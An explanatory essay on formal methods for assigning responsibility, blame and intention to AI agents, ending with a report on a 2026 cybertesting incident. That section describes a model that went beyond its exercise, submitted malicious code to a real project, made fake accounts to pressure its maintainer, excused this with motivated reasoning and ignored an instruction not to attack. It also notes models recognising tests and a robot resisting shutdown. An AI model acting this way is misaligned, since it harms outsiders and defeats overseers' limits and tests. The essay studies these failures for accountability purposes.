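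Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k, the number of other votes that must change before a voter's own vote is decisive, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, and each has degree 1. The five who voted against have degree 0.

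Now suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay a forged invoice for $90,000. A filter from another supplier should block it but doesn't, and an employee who should review the payment approves it without reading it. The company loses the money only if all three fail:

> loss = agent proposes the payment AND filter misses it AND reviewer approves it

Changing any one of these acts would have prevented the loss, so k is 0 for each, and all three have degree 1. The degrees add up to 3, so they cannot be shares of the damages. A degree of 1 means only that the party could have prevented the loss alone, given what the others did.

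Adding safeguards doesn't change this. If the company had installed seven more filters and they had all failed too, ten parties would have degree 1. The degree is more informative when every safeguard works. Two of the three would have to fail before the last became decisive, so each has degree 1/3 for keeping the money safe. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree this way to measure how many simultaneous failures a system can tolerate.

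### Dividing the whole among the parties

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares that add up to the whole loss. For the forged invoice, we start with nobody failing, add the failures one at a time, and note which one brings about the loss. A party's share here is the fraction of all possible orders in which its failure brings about the loss. There are six orders, and the loss always appears with the last failure. Each party comes last in two of the six, so each has a share of one third, or $30,000.

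The shares can be unequal. Suppose the software blocks a payment only if the filter and the reviewer both reject it. The harm still requires the agent's proposal, but now only one of the two safeguards has to fail.

| | Agent | Filter | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three failures needed** | | | |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Either safeguard's failure is enough** | | | |
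| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) justifies using the Shapley value to divide a group's blame by showing that it is the only method that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom is that if a member contributes more to the blame of every group in one scenario than in another, that member's share should be larger in the first scenario.

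The axioms do not determine who counts as a party. If the company runs the filter itself and employs the reviewer, the only parties are the company and the agent's developer, and each has a share of one half when all three failures are needed. Counting the filter and the reviewer separately would make the company's share two thirds. A business could therefore change its share by moving a safeguard into a subsidiary, unless the rules fix how to count the parties.

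An equal division also does not reflect how carefully each party behaved. The filter's supplier may have met every industry standard, while the reviewer approved the payment without looking at it.

### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern define a party's *degree of blame* as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. The person with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

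The same method gives the reviewer's blame. Suppose the reviewer believes that one invoice in 50 is forged, that the agent will propose paying every forged invoice, and that the filter misses one forgery in 20. Approving an invoice unread then causes a loss with probability 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. The reviewer's degree of responsibility would be 1 in that case and 0 in all others, so the degree of blame is 0.001.

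If the filter's supplier has warned that the filter misses half of all forgeries, blame rises to 0.01. If a colleague has told the reviewer that this invoice is forged and has passed the filter, blame is 1.

The result depends on which beliefs investigators use. If they use the reviewer's own beliefs, a reviewer who never opened the supplier's warning would get less blame than one who read it, which rewards ignorance. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed, but high if it is based on what the doctor should have known from the medical literature and a simple test. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court would have to decide which to use.

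### What else a party could have done

Blame in this sense leaves out what the alternatives would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare an act with each alternative and calculate

> (reduction in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

The *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest result for any alternative. N must be larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. They accept that the choice of N is partly subjective.

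Suppose approving an invoice unread has a 1% chance of causing a loss, and reading it would lower that to 0.1%, a reduction of 0.009. If reading takes 5 minutes and N is 50 minutes, the reviewer's blameworthiness is 0.009 × 45/50 = 0.0081. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, blameworthiness falls to 0.0018. An employer who makes careful review very time-consuming reduces the reviewer's blameworthiness, and investigators should then examine the employer's decision as well.

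In large groups, the formula can assign each member almost no blame for a harm the group could have prevented. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a fishing community whose stocks will collapse if more than a few people overfish. If everyone justifiably expects the others to overfish, one person's restraint would make little difference, so each person's blameworthiness is near 0. Yet the group has a blameworthiness near 1, because together its members could have prevented the collapse. The same would happen if a thousand AI agents together overloaded a shared server. This is a reason to measure the group's blame first and then divide it among the members.

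This account separates intention from blameworthiness. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy, in this technical sense, for the one death, even though they aimed to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test for intention by asking whether the person would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combines causation with belief. A party is responsible for an outcome if its act caused the outcome and it believed that some alternative would have either

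- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the party less likely to be a cause of it.

The second option covers a firing squad of ten in which every rifle is loaded and each member is sure that the others will shoot. No member can lower the probability of death, so all ten have a blameworthiness of 0 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. On his definition all ten are responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it more likely.

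Avoiding being a cause comes second for good reason. In an earlier account by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, the only test is whether a party minimised its chance of causing the outcome. Beckers imagines a bomb that one person has a 60% chance of setting off. A second person flips a switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, flipping the switch has a 40% chance of being a cause of the explosion, and leaving it alone has a 60% chance. The earlier account would excuse the second person for minimising their chance of being a cause, which is absurd because they made the explosion certain.

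Beckers also rejects Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. Suppose A loads B's gun, B decides not to shoot, and C, who shoots only if B doesn't, kills a prisoner. The 2016 version of the definition counts A's loading as part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger. Beckers objects that a gun nobody fired cannot have contributed to the death. Beckers starts from the test Porter and colleagues use, under which an act must be a necessary element of a set of conditions that sufficed for the outcome. The set must consist of things that actually happened, and a different act must not have led to the outcome by the same route.

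### What a party could have prevented

In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) distinguish accounts of responsibility that start from events, such as Chockler and Halpern's, from those that start from what agents know and can do. In one of their examples, a self-driving car turns a corner and hits a pedestrian whom a building had hidden from view. The car could have turned the other way, but it had no information that this would be safer. This lack of information might excuse the car, unless it could have got the information from another car or a camera on the building.

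Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, make such distinctions precise. They describe a situation as a game tree, which shows every possible sequence of moves and what each player can and cannot observe. A group of players can then be responsible for a harm in three ways:

- **Forward responsibility:** from the start, the group had a strategy that would prevent the harm whatever the others did.
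- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in what actually happened, the group could still have guaranteed prevention, using only what its members knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** the group could have prevented the harm if it had known what the others would do.

In each case, the group must contain nobody it doesn't need.

Suppose two agents each choose one of two formats for a shared database, without communicating, and the data become unreadable if the formats differ. After a mismatch, each agent is causally responsible, because choosing the other format would have prevented it. Neither is strategically responsible, because neither could have guaranteed a match without knowing the other's choice. Only the pair is strategically responsible, since together they could have agreed on a format. This suggests that whoever set them up without a way to communicate is responsible,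 but that person appears in the result only if the model includes the set-up as a move.

Baier and colleagues prove that if players remember their own past moves and observations, any group that could have guaranteed safety from the start contains a strategically responsible group, whichever harmful history occurs. A developer can therefore use the model before deployment to find out who would be able to prevent each possible failure. A computer can check a given group in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree grows very quickly with the number of moves.

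They also prove that causal backward responsibility matches the but-for test when they translate a causal model into a game. Kerkhove and colleagues prove a similar connection for Halpern and Pearl's definition. The main difference between the approaches is therefore that a causal model holds the other parties' behaviour fixed, while a strategic model identifies what one party could have guaranteed whatever the others did.

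### Shares of a probability

Game trees are awkward to use when actions have uncertain effects. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to probabilities instead. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2; if car 2 brakes, it fails with probability 0.6. Neither car brakes, so they are certain to crash.

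Even if both had braked, they would have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib assign this part to nobody and divide the remaining 0.88. If only car 1 had failed to brake, the probability of a crash would have been 0.6, and if only car 2 had, it would have been 0.2. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

> car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
> car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

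Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. This is sensible if the cars' brakes were beyond anyone's control, but it can reward negligence. If car 2 had no working brakes, its share would be 0 and car 1's would be 0.8. To avoid this result, the model must include the owner's earlier decision not to repair the brakes.

Mu and Najib add such shares to a logic for stating properties of agents, so that a model checker can test a claim such as "car 1's degree of responsibility is at most 0.5". They prove that this checking is in PSPACE, so it needs only polynomial memory, though possibly exponential time. Adding responsibility does not raise this bound above that of the original logic.

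Another of their theorems is wrong as stated. They claim that a broader definition of the harm never reduces a party's share, provided the broader harm was avoidable. But if two agents each make a bad payment, agent 1's share is 1 for the harm "agent 1 made a bad payment" and ½ for the broader harm "somebody made a bad payment", because either payment is enough to cause the broader harm. The parties therefore have a reason to argue about how investigators describe the harm, as well as about who caused it.

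### Risks that came to nothing

Mu and Najib divide a probability among the parties, so each party's share is the same whether or not a crash occurs. Most accounts of responsibility require an actual harm, but the law sometimes doesn't. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) cites reckless driving and leaving a gun within a child's reach as such cases. The paper compares three definitions of responsibility for a risk, using two examples.

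In one example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical AI can choose treatment A, B or C, which reduce that risk to 55%, 30% and 10% respectively. In the other, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005%, and pulling into a car park reduces it to zero.

| A party is responsible if it knowingly | Medical AI | Car |
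|---|---|---|
| exceeds a fixed limit that it could have met | Depends on the limit | Speeding up, if the limit is 0.001% |
| fails to choose the lowest available risk | Treatments A and B | Speeding up or keeping its speed |
| raises the risk above its starting level | None | Speeding up |

Requiring the lowest possible risk gives the right result for the patient, but it would forbid the car to drive anywhere. The car could drive if only an increase in risk were forbidden, but that rule would also excuse an AI that chooses treatment A when C is available. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore don't recommend one definition for every setting. Their logic can express all three, and a computer can check them in polynomial time.

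If the company in the invoice example switches off its filter for a month and no forgeries arrive, every measure that requires a loss is 0. The company has still raised the risk, and a regulator could act on that before any money is lost.

### The records that investigators need

All these measures assume that investigators have a good model of what happened. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that today's AI agents don't leave the records needed to build one. They want companies to record

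- how the models, tools and other components depend on one another,
- which party developed, deployed or maintains each component,
- each step the agents took, in enough detail to estimate what would have happened without a given party's decisions,
- what each party knew or should have known at the time, and which harms it could reasonably have foreseen, and
- each party's duties, and how much weight to give considerations such as law, technical standards and professional practice, all agreed before deployment.

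One proposal defines a party's *causal contribution* as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability with that party's relevant decisions removed. The party's responsibility is proportional to this contribution if it could have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. Any responsibility the parties do not bear goes to institutions, such as certification bodies, that could have closed the gap but failed to.

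These conditions fix the ratio between the parties' shares but not their size, so somebody still has to decide how much institutions should bear. If two parties contributed equally and both could have foreseen the harm, they could each bear 50%, or each bear 10% and leave 80% to institutions.

Hu and colleagues also trained monitors that read an agent's steps and estimate the risk that its task will fail. On four sets of test tasks, the monitors did better than random guessing and a language model without special training. In one set of web tasks, a badly aimed search query put the agent in a state with an estimated failure risk of 51%. The researchers attribute this to the developer of the search tool, who had not specified its limits.

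These monitors could help people intervene early, but predicting a failure is easier than measuring a party's contribution to it. A 51% risk doesn't show how much lower the risk would have been if the developer had specified the limits. To find out, investigators would have to change the tool and run the task again. Because a language model can act differently each time, investigators would need many runs with the same model, prompts and data.

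### Two agents delete one database

Suppose two companies supply maintenance agents to the same customer. Because of unrelated bugs, both agents send a command to delete the customer's only database. Agent A's command arrives 20 milliseconds before agent B's and deletes everything. B's command finds nothing to delete. Each supplier should have thought that there was a 10% chance of losing the database even if its own agent did nothing. The accounts disagree sharply about this case:

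- On the **but-for test**, neither agent alone is a cause, since the other would have deleted the database anyway.
- On Chockler and Halpern's measure, A has degree 1 and B has 0. If investigators refuse to consider a world in which B's command fails for no reason, A's degree is ½.
- On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, both have a blameworthiness of 0.9 if holding back would have cost nothing, because sending the command raised the chance of the loss from 10% to 100%.
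- On Beckers's definition, using what each supplier should have believed, only A is responsible, since B's command caused nothing.
- On the game-based accounts of Baier and colleagues and Mu and Najib, each has a share of one half.
- On Hu and colleagues' definition, each contribution is 0 if the other agent's command still runs in the replay, which leaves the whole loss to institutions.

Baier and colleagues defend the equal shares with the example of two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time without knowing of each other. Physics determines which bullet arrives first, but Baier and colleagues would hold both assassins responsible. They also object to explaining A's role by imagining that B's command fails, because no agent chose that failure. Beckers discusses a similar case and agrees that the slower assassin's act is blameworthy, but denies that the slower assassin is responsible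 for the death.

So both sides can condemn what B did, and they disagree only about whether B must answer for this loss. Which view to use depends on what the measure is for. A customer deciding which agents to switch off should treat A and B alike, because the 20-millisecond difference was luck and either agent could delete the next database. The order does matter when deciding who caused this loss, and B's supplier can reasonably object to paying for a deletion its agent didn't carry out.

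The choice of model also depends on the records. If the two suppliers' clocks differ by more than 20 milliseconds, and the database kept no log of its own, nobody can establish which command arrived first. Investigators would then have to use a model that leaves out the order of arrival. In that model, Chockler and Halpern's measure also gives each agent a degree of responsibility of ½.

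## Can formal analysis tell intended harm from negligence and accident?

Bugs caused the two agents to delete the customer's database. Suppose instead that agent A's supplier had built it to destroy data whenever it could. The log would look the same, and A's degree of responsibility would still be 1. Investigators would need to find out why the agent acted, since most legal systems treat intended harm more severely than carelessness or bad luck.

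Investigators can read an agent's goals if it keeps an explicit list of them, but a trained agent has no such list. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, therefore use a functional account of intention, which depends only on how the agent behaves in the situation that occurred and in similar ones. They argue that courts already judge people similarly, because a court can't observe a defendant's thoughts and instead asks whether the facts fit purposeful behaviour. An agent's behaviour can fit that description even if the agent has no mind. Judson and colleagues regard today's systems as "fancy toasters" that act for a person or company, who is responsible for them.

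### How soid questions a program

A lawyer can ask a driver what they would have done if the other car had signalled left. Judson and colleagues built a tool, soid, that answers such questions about a program by translating the questions into logic. It needs the program's code and the program's log of the incident.

Suppose a car's program contains a single rule: go if the other car signals right, and otherwise wait. The log shows that the other car signalled right. An investigation with soid has four steps:

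1. The investigator picks the critical moment, and soid turns the log for that moment into a formula, here "signal = right".
2. The investigator describes a situation, either the actual one or a variation on it, and a behaviour to look for, such as "the car waits".
3. soid runs the program with symbols in place of the values that may vary. Wherever the code branches, it follows every branch that the situation allows. This technique, called *symbolic execution*, turns the code into a formula: "(signal = right AND go) OR (signal ≠ right AND wait)".
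4. An SMT solver decides whether the formulas for the situation, the code and the behaviour can all be true together.

The tool can answer three kinds of question:

- What did the agent do? The solver looks for a way to combine the logged signal and the code with "wait". There is none, so the car went.
- What might the agent have done? The investigator allows any signal except the one that really occurred. The solver looks for a case in which the car waits, and finds one with the signal set to left.
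- What would the agent have done in every such case? If the investigator asks whether the car would have gone whatever the signal, the solver returns the left signal as a counterexample, so the answer is no.

Each answer is a theorem about the code. When the solver finds a particular case, the investigator can examine it to choose the next question, as a lawyer would in cross-examination.

soid keeps the surroundings fixed after the critical moment. It therefore establishes what the car would have decided, not whether it would then have crashed. This has the advantage that investigators need no model of the traffic. They do have to set a time limit for the decision, because a program in an unfamiliar situation might otherwise run forever.

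### Three cars and one crash

In Judson and colleagues' main example, a car without the right of way reaches a junction. According to its log, another car is signalling a right turn, so the way seems clear. It drives in, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The car is at fault because it didn't have the right of way, but three very different designs could have produced this crash:

- A *standard* car drives carefully but relies on other drivers' signals, as people commonly do.
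- An *impatient* car drives on regardless of the risk.
- A *pathological* car looks for opportunities to crash without flagrantly breaking traffic laws, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud.

Two questions separate them:

| Car | Could a different signal have made it wait? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
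| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The standard car went because of the signal, which made no difference to the other two. Only the pathological car would wait when the road was clear, because waiting might lure the other car into driving in front of it.

To test the tool, Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a small driving program in a simulated town. They rewarded the standard car for speed and penalised it heavily for crashing. They rewarded the impatient car only for speed, and the pathological car mostly for crashing. They therefore knew what the tool should conclude about each car, which nobody knows in a real investigation. The designs were also easier to tell apart than most real ones, since manufacturers rarely reward a car for crashing.

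These are the approximate times that soid needed:

| Question | Paths through the code | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car go? | 1 | 4 seconds |
| Could a different signal have made it wait? | 3 | 8 seconds |
| The same question, with an irrelevant third car nearby | 3 | 17 seconds |
| Could it have waited, with any signal and the other car anywhere in a range of positions? | 19 | 2 to 5 minutes |

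Of the questions timed, the one about positions is closest to the question about baiting. The standard and pathological cars could both have waited for at least one position of the other car in the range, but the impatient car could not. The answers to this question and the one about signals together distinguish all three cars. But a car that waits when the other car is in a certain position may just be cautious, so investigators would have to look at the particular case before calling it baiting.

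Asking about a range of positions took roughly 20 to 30 times as long as asking about signals. There are only three possible signals, but a position can take an enormous number of values, and different values lead to different branches. Most of the extra time went on following those branches. Judson and colleagues acknowledge that this could seriously limit practical use, because questions about trained agents naturally involve ranges.

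Another example looks more like carelessness. A program estimates people's health risk from their height and weight. It is designed for metres and kilograms but receives inches and pounds. For someone who is 70 inches tall and weighs 250 pounds, the correct body mass index is about 36, but the program calculates 0.05 and may report a low risk. The learned part of the program works correctly, so investigators who examined only that part would miss the mistake. soid analyses the whole program, and in about 4 seconds it established that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result.

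Neither example shows what a program's makers intended. A company could build something like the pathological car by making a mistake in the reward function, and a malicious company could exploit a unit error it had noticed. To establish negligence, investigators also need evidence about people, such as whether they tested the program and what the tests showed.

### The scope of agency and the intention quotient

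soid gives yes-or-no answers, but many actions only change the probability of harm. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close an agent's policy comes to the one most likely to cause the harm. They describe the agent and its surroundings as an MDP. For each state, a model checker calculates the probability of harm under the agent's own policy, and the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy allowed in the comparison. Two numbers follow:

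> scope of agency = highest probability − lowest probability
>
> intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest probability) / scope of agency

Suppose that in some state the probability of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1 under the safest policy, 0.9 under the most dangerous one, and 0.7 under the car's own policy. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the car has a lot of influence over the outcome. The intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75, so the probability under the car's policy is three quarters of the way from that of the safest policy to that of the most dangerous one.

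The quotient means little when the scope is small. On sheet ice, the probability might be 0.68 at best and 0.70 at worst. A car whose policy gives 0.70 has a quotient of 1, even though no policy could have done much better.

For a whole run, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope over all the states. They also average the quotient, weighting each state by its scope. If a run consisted of the two states above, its scope would be 0.41 and its quotient would be (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 1)/0.82, or about 0.76. The state on the ice hardly affects the quotient because its scope is only 0.02.

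### A pedestrian behind a truck

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated accident. A car approaches a crosswalk on a slippery road, its view blocked by a parked truck, and hits a pedestrian who steps out. The model has about 120,000 states, which combine the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed, and the conditions. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast. The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves would otherwise set the standard for safety.

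If the scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intention, and a quotient of 0.25 or less counts as evidence against it. Any other result is inconclusive.

The accident itself was inconclusive. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, so even the best driving could have done little. The program therefore generated variations in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian was more or less cautious, or the truck was gone. It added them five at a time and recalculated the averages:

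| Runs, including the accident | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 runs and about five minutes of computing, the method found evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. It could not reach a conclusion about a second car, whose scope was 0.64 but whose quotient was still 0.53 after 100 runs, the program's limit. For a third car, the quotient was 0.14 after 26 runs, which counts as evidence that it did not intend the collision. In the original accident, the three cars had been almost impossible to tell apart.

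The extra runs are good evidence of how a car tends to drive, but they don't change how much influence it had over the actual accident. A court could accept that the first car drives at people when it can, and still conclude that its choices that day made little difference.

A small scope doesn't establish that a collision was a pure accident, either. A car that approaches a crosswalk too fast may be unable to avoid a pedestrian by the time one appears. An analysis that begins at that moment would show almost no scope and miss the careless approach. To detect negligence, investigators have to start the run early enough to include the approach.

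The quotient also can't separate intention from recklessness. Suppose a car will collide with probability 0.1 if it brakes and 0.9 if it accelerates, and it accelerates. Its quotient is 1 whether its designers rewarded it for hitting people or only for arriving early. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention, partly because an agent's beliefs are unknown. But a high quotient can mislead even when the agent's beliefs are known, as it does for a car rewarded only for arriving early.

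### Would the agent act differently if the outcome were certain?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention that does separate these two cars. The definition uses *structural causal influence models*, which add variables for an agent's decisions and utility to structural causal models. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action if some alternative had been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

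In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4, he gains 6 by setting the fire and 0 by doing nothing.

- If the insurer would pay even without a fire, doing nothing would bring him 10. The fire would no longer be worthwhile, so Bob intended to get the payout.
- If something else would destroy Alice's car anyway, doing nothing would still bring him 0. He would still prefer the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

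Bob knew that the car would burn, so this result doesn't excuse him. Some legal definitions of intention include side effects that are almost certain, but Ward and colleagues deliberately leave such side effects out.

The definition does count the means to an end as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not need to resist if nobody could switch it off.

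If the pedestrian would be hit whatever the car did, the car built for speed would still accelerate to arrive sooner, so it did not intend the collision. The car built to hit people would gain nothing by accelerating, so it did intend the collision.

An agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice. It also corrects a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, under which an agent can intend an outcome it can't influence. For example, a video app's algorithm might get its best result when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. Under the older account, the algorithm could intend this even if its recommendations don't make anyone sleepy. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that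 outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

They give two versions of the definition. *Subjective* intention depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility function, which investigators usually don't know. *Behavioural* intention requires only observation: fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if

- the agent always chooses the best policy for its utility function, even after any change to its surroundings, and
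- the agent chooses its policy over an alternative only when that policy scores strictly higher, so it doesn't continue out of habit when nothing depends on it.

Real agents meet these conditions only approximately. The behavioural test still gives sensible results for a simple trained agent in CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the far right, so it had never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

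Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it gave advice about the aspirin. GPT-4 had, by that test, intended the user to get help.

Another result is doubtful. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

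Investigators testing any language model can hold an outcome fixed only by telling the model about it, and the added sentence can change much more than the outcome. If the model's answer then changes, that is weak evidence of intention unless the investigators can rule out other effects of the wording.

### Replaying a language model's decisions

After a serious incident in 2026, investigators asked such questions about a far more capable agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access and without the company's usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and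 affected real people and organisations.

In the most severe case, the AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason for this, the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation with counterfactual replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

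An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary to save space. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator responded to each action, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

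With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section telling it not to.

Correcting the model's mistake about the maintainer did not stop the attack, so the mistake doesn't explain the attack well. The model's reasons for regarding the maintainer as simulated were also poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think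 the likely motive was to finish the task.

This resembles recklessness more than an accident or a wish to hurt somebody. Investigators could test for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense by giving the agent the protected data and seeing whether it still attacked. If it no longer attacked, the original attack was a means of completing the task. The replays tested the agent's knowledge instead, by changing what it had been told about its target.

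Six of the seven models in these replays frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The models had explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the cases where they attacked, depending on the model.

An agent's reasons for not attacking are also informative, because an agent that stops only at an obstacle may carry on when the obstacle is gone. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the other runs, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of runs, and its reasons for not doing so were mostly that an attack would be harmful or against the rules.

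### What replays can and cannot establish

A replay addresses the same kind of question as soid, but by sampling. Sampling is enough to show that an agent *might* do something. The three attacks in 25 samples prove that Mythos 5 can attack in the simulation despite an instruction not to, and more samples would not change that.

Sampling can't establish what an agent would do in every case. With 3 attacks in 25 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate is about 3% to 31%. By contrast, soid could prove that the impatient car would have gone whatever the signal.

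Nobody can yet run soid on Mythos 5. The 2023 version of the tool does not support deep neural networks or programs that use randomness. A language model is a deep neural network with billions of weights, and it usually picks its words partly at random. Investigators could still apply the method to the conventional software around a model by treating the model's output as an unknown value. For the invoice agent, they could ask whether the software would have refused every payment above the approved total, whatever the model proposed.

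An agent may also notice that a replay is a test. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked in the replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it so often recognised that they were simulated. In the 100 scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

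Even so, the replays are much better evidence than the original log, because they showed that the plausible excuse in the log made little difference to what Mythos 5 did.

### What could change a verdict?

People choose the thresholds for the intention quotient, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.5. With an upper threshold of 0.5, the car whose result was undecided at 0.53 would have shown evidence of intention. Regulators could fix the thresholds before any accident, as with the braking limits in RSS.

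The choice of alternatives can matter just as much. In the earlier example, the probability of harm was 0.1 under the safest policy, 0.9 under the most dangerous and 0.7 under the car's own. Suppose the safest policy requires driving at walking pace, and the manufacturer persuades investigators to exclude it as unreasonable. If the safest remaining policy has a probability of 0.6, the scope falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the quotient from 0.75 to 0.33. The evidence of intention then disappears even though the car's behaviour hasn't changed.

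An error in the model can have the same effect. If investigators assume the road was dry when it was icy, they may think that braking would have reduced the risk to 0.1 when it would only have reduced it to 0.6. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a correct model of everything relevant to the accident, and that such models are often unavailable.

soid doesn't need a model of the road, but its proofs apply only if the log is accurate and the code is the code that ran. A manufacturer could hand over a cleaner version of the program, or write one that behaves differently under examination, as some carmakers did with software that cheated emissions tests. Judson and colleagues suggest tamper-resistant logs, and cryptographic methods that can prove which program produced a given result.

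An agent's beliefs are harder to establish. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way. A model that records only the positions of people and cars would not show this.

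Similarly, the quotient compares the car with policies that can respond to the pedestrian's position even while the truck hides them. A car that accelerates because it sees an empty road could therefore appear to be aiming at the pedestrian. A fairer comparison would include only policies limited to the information the car had.

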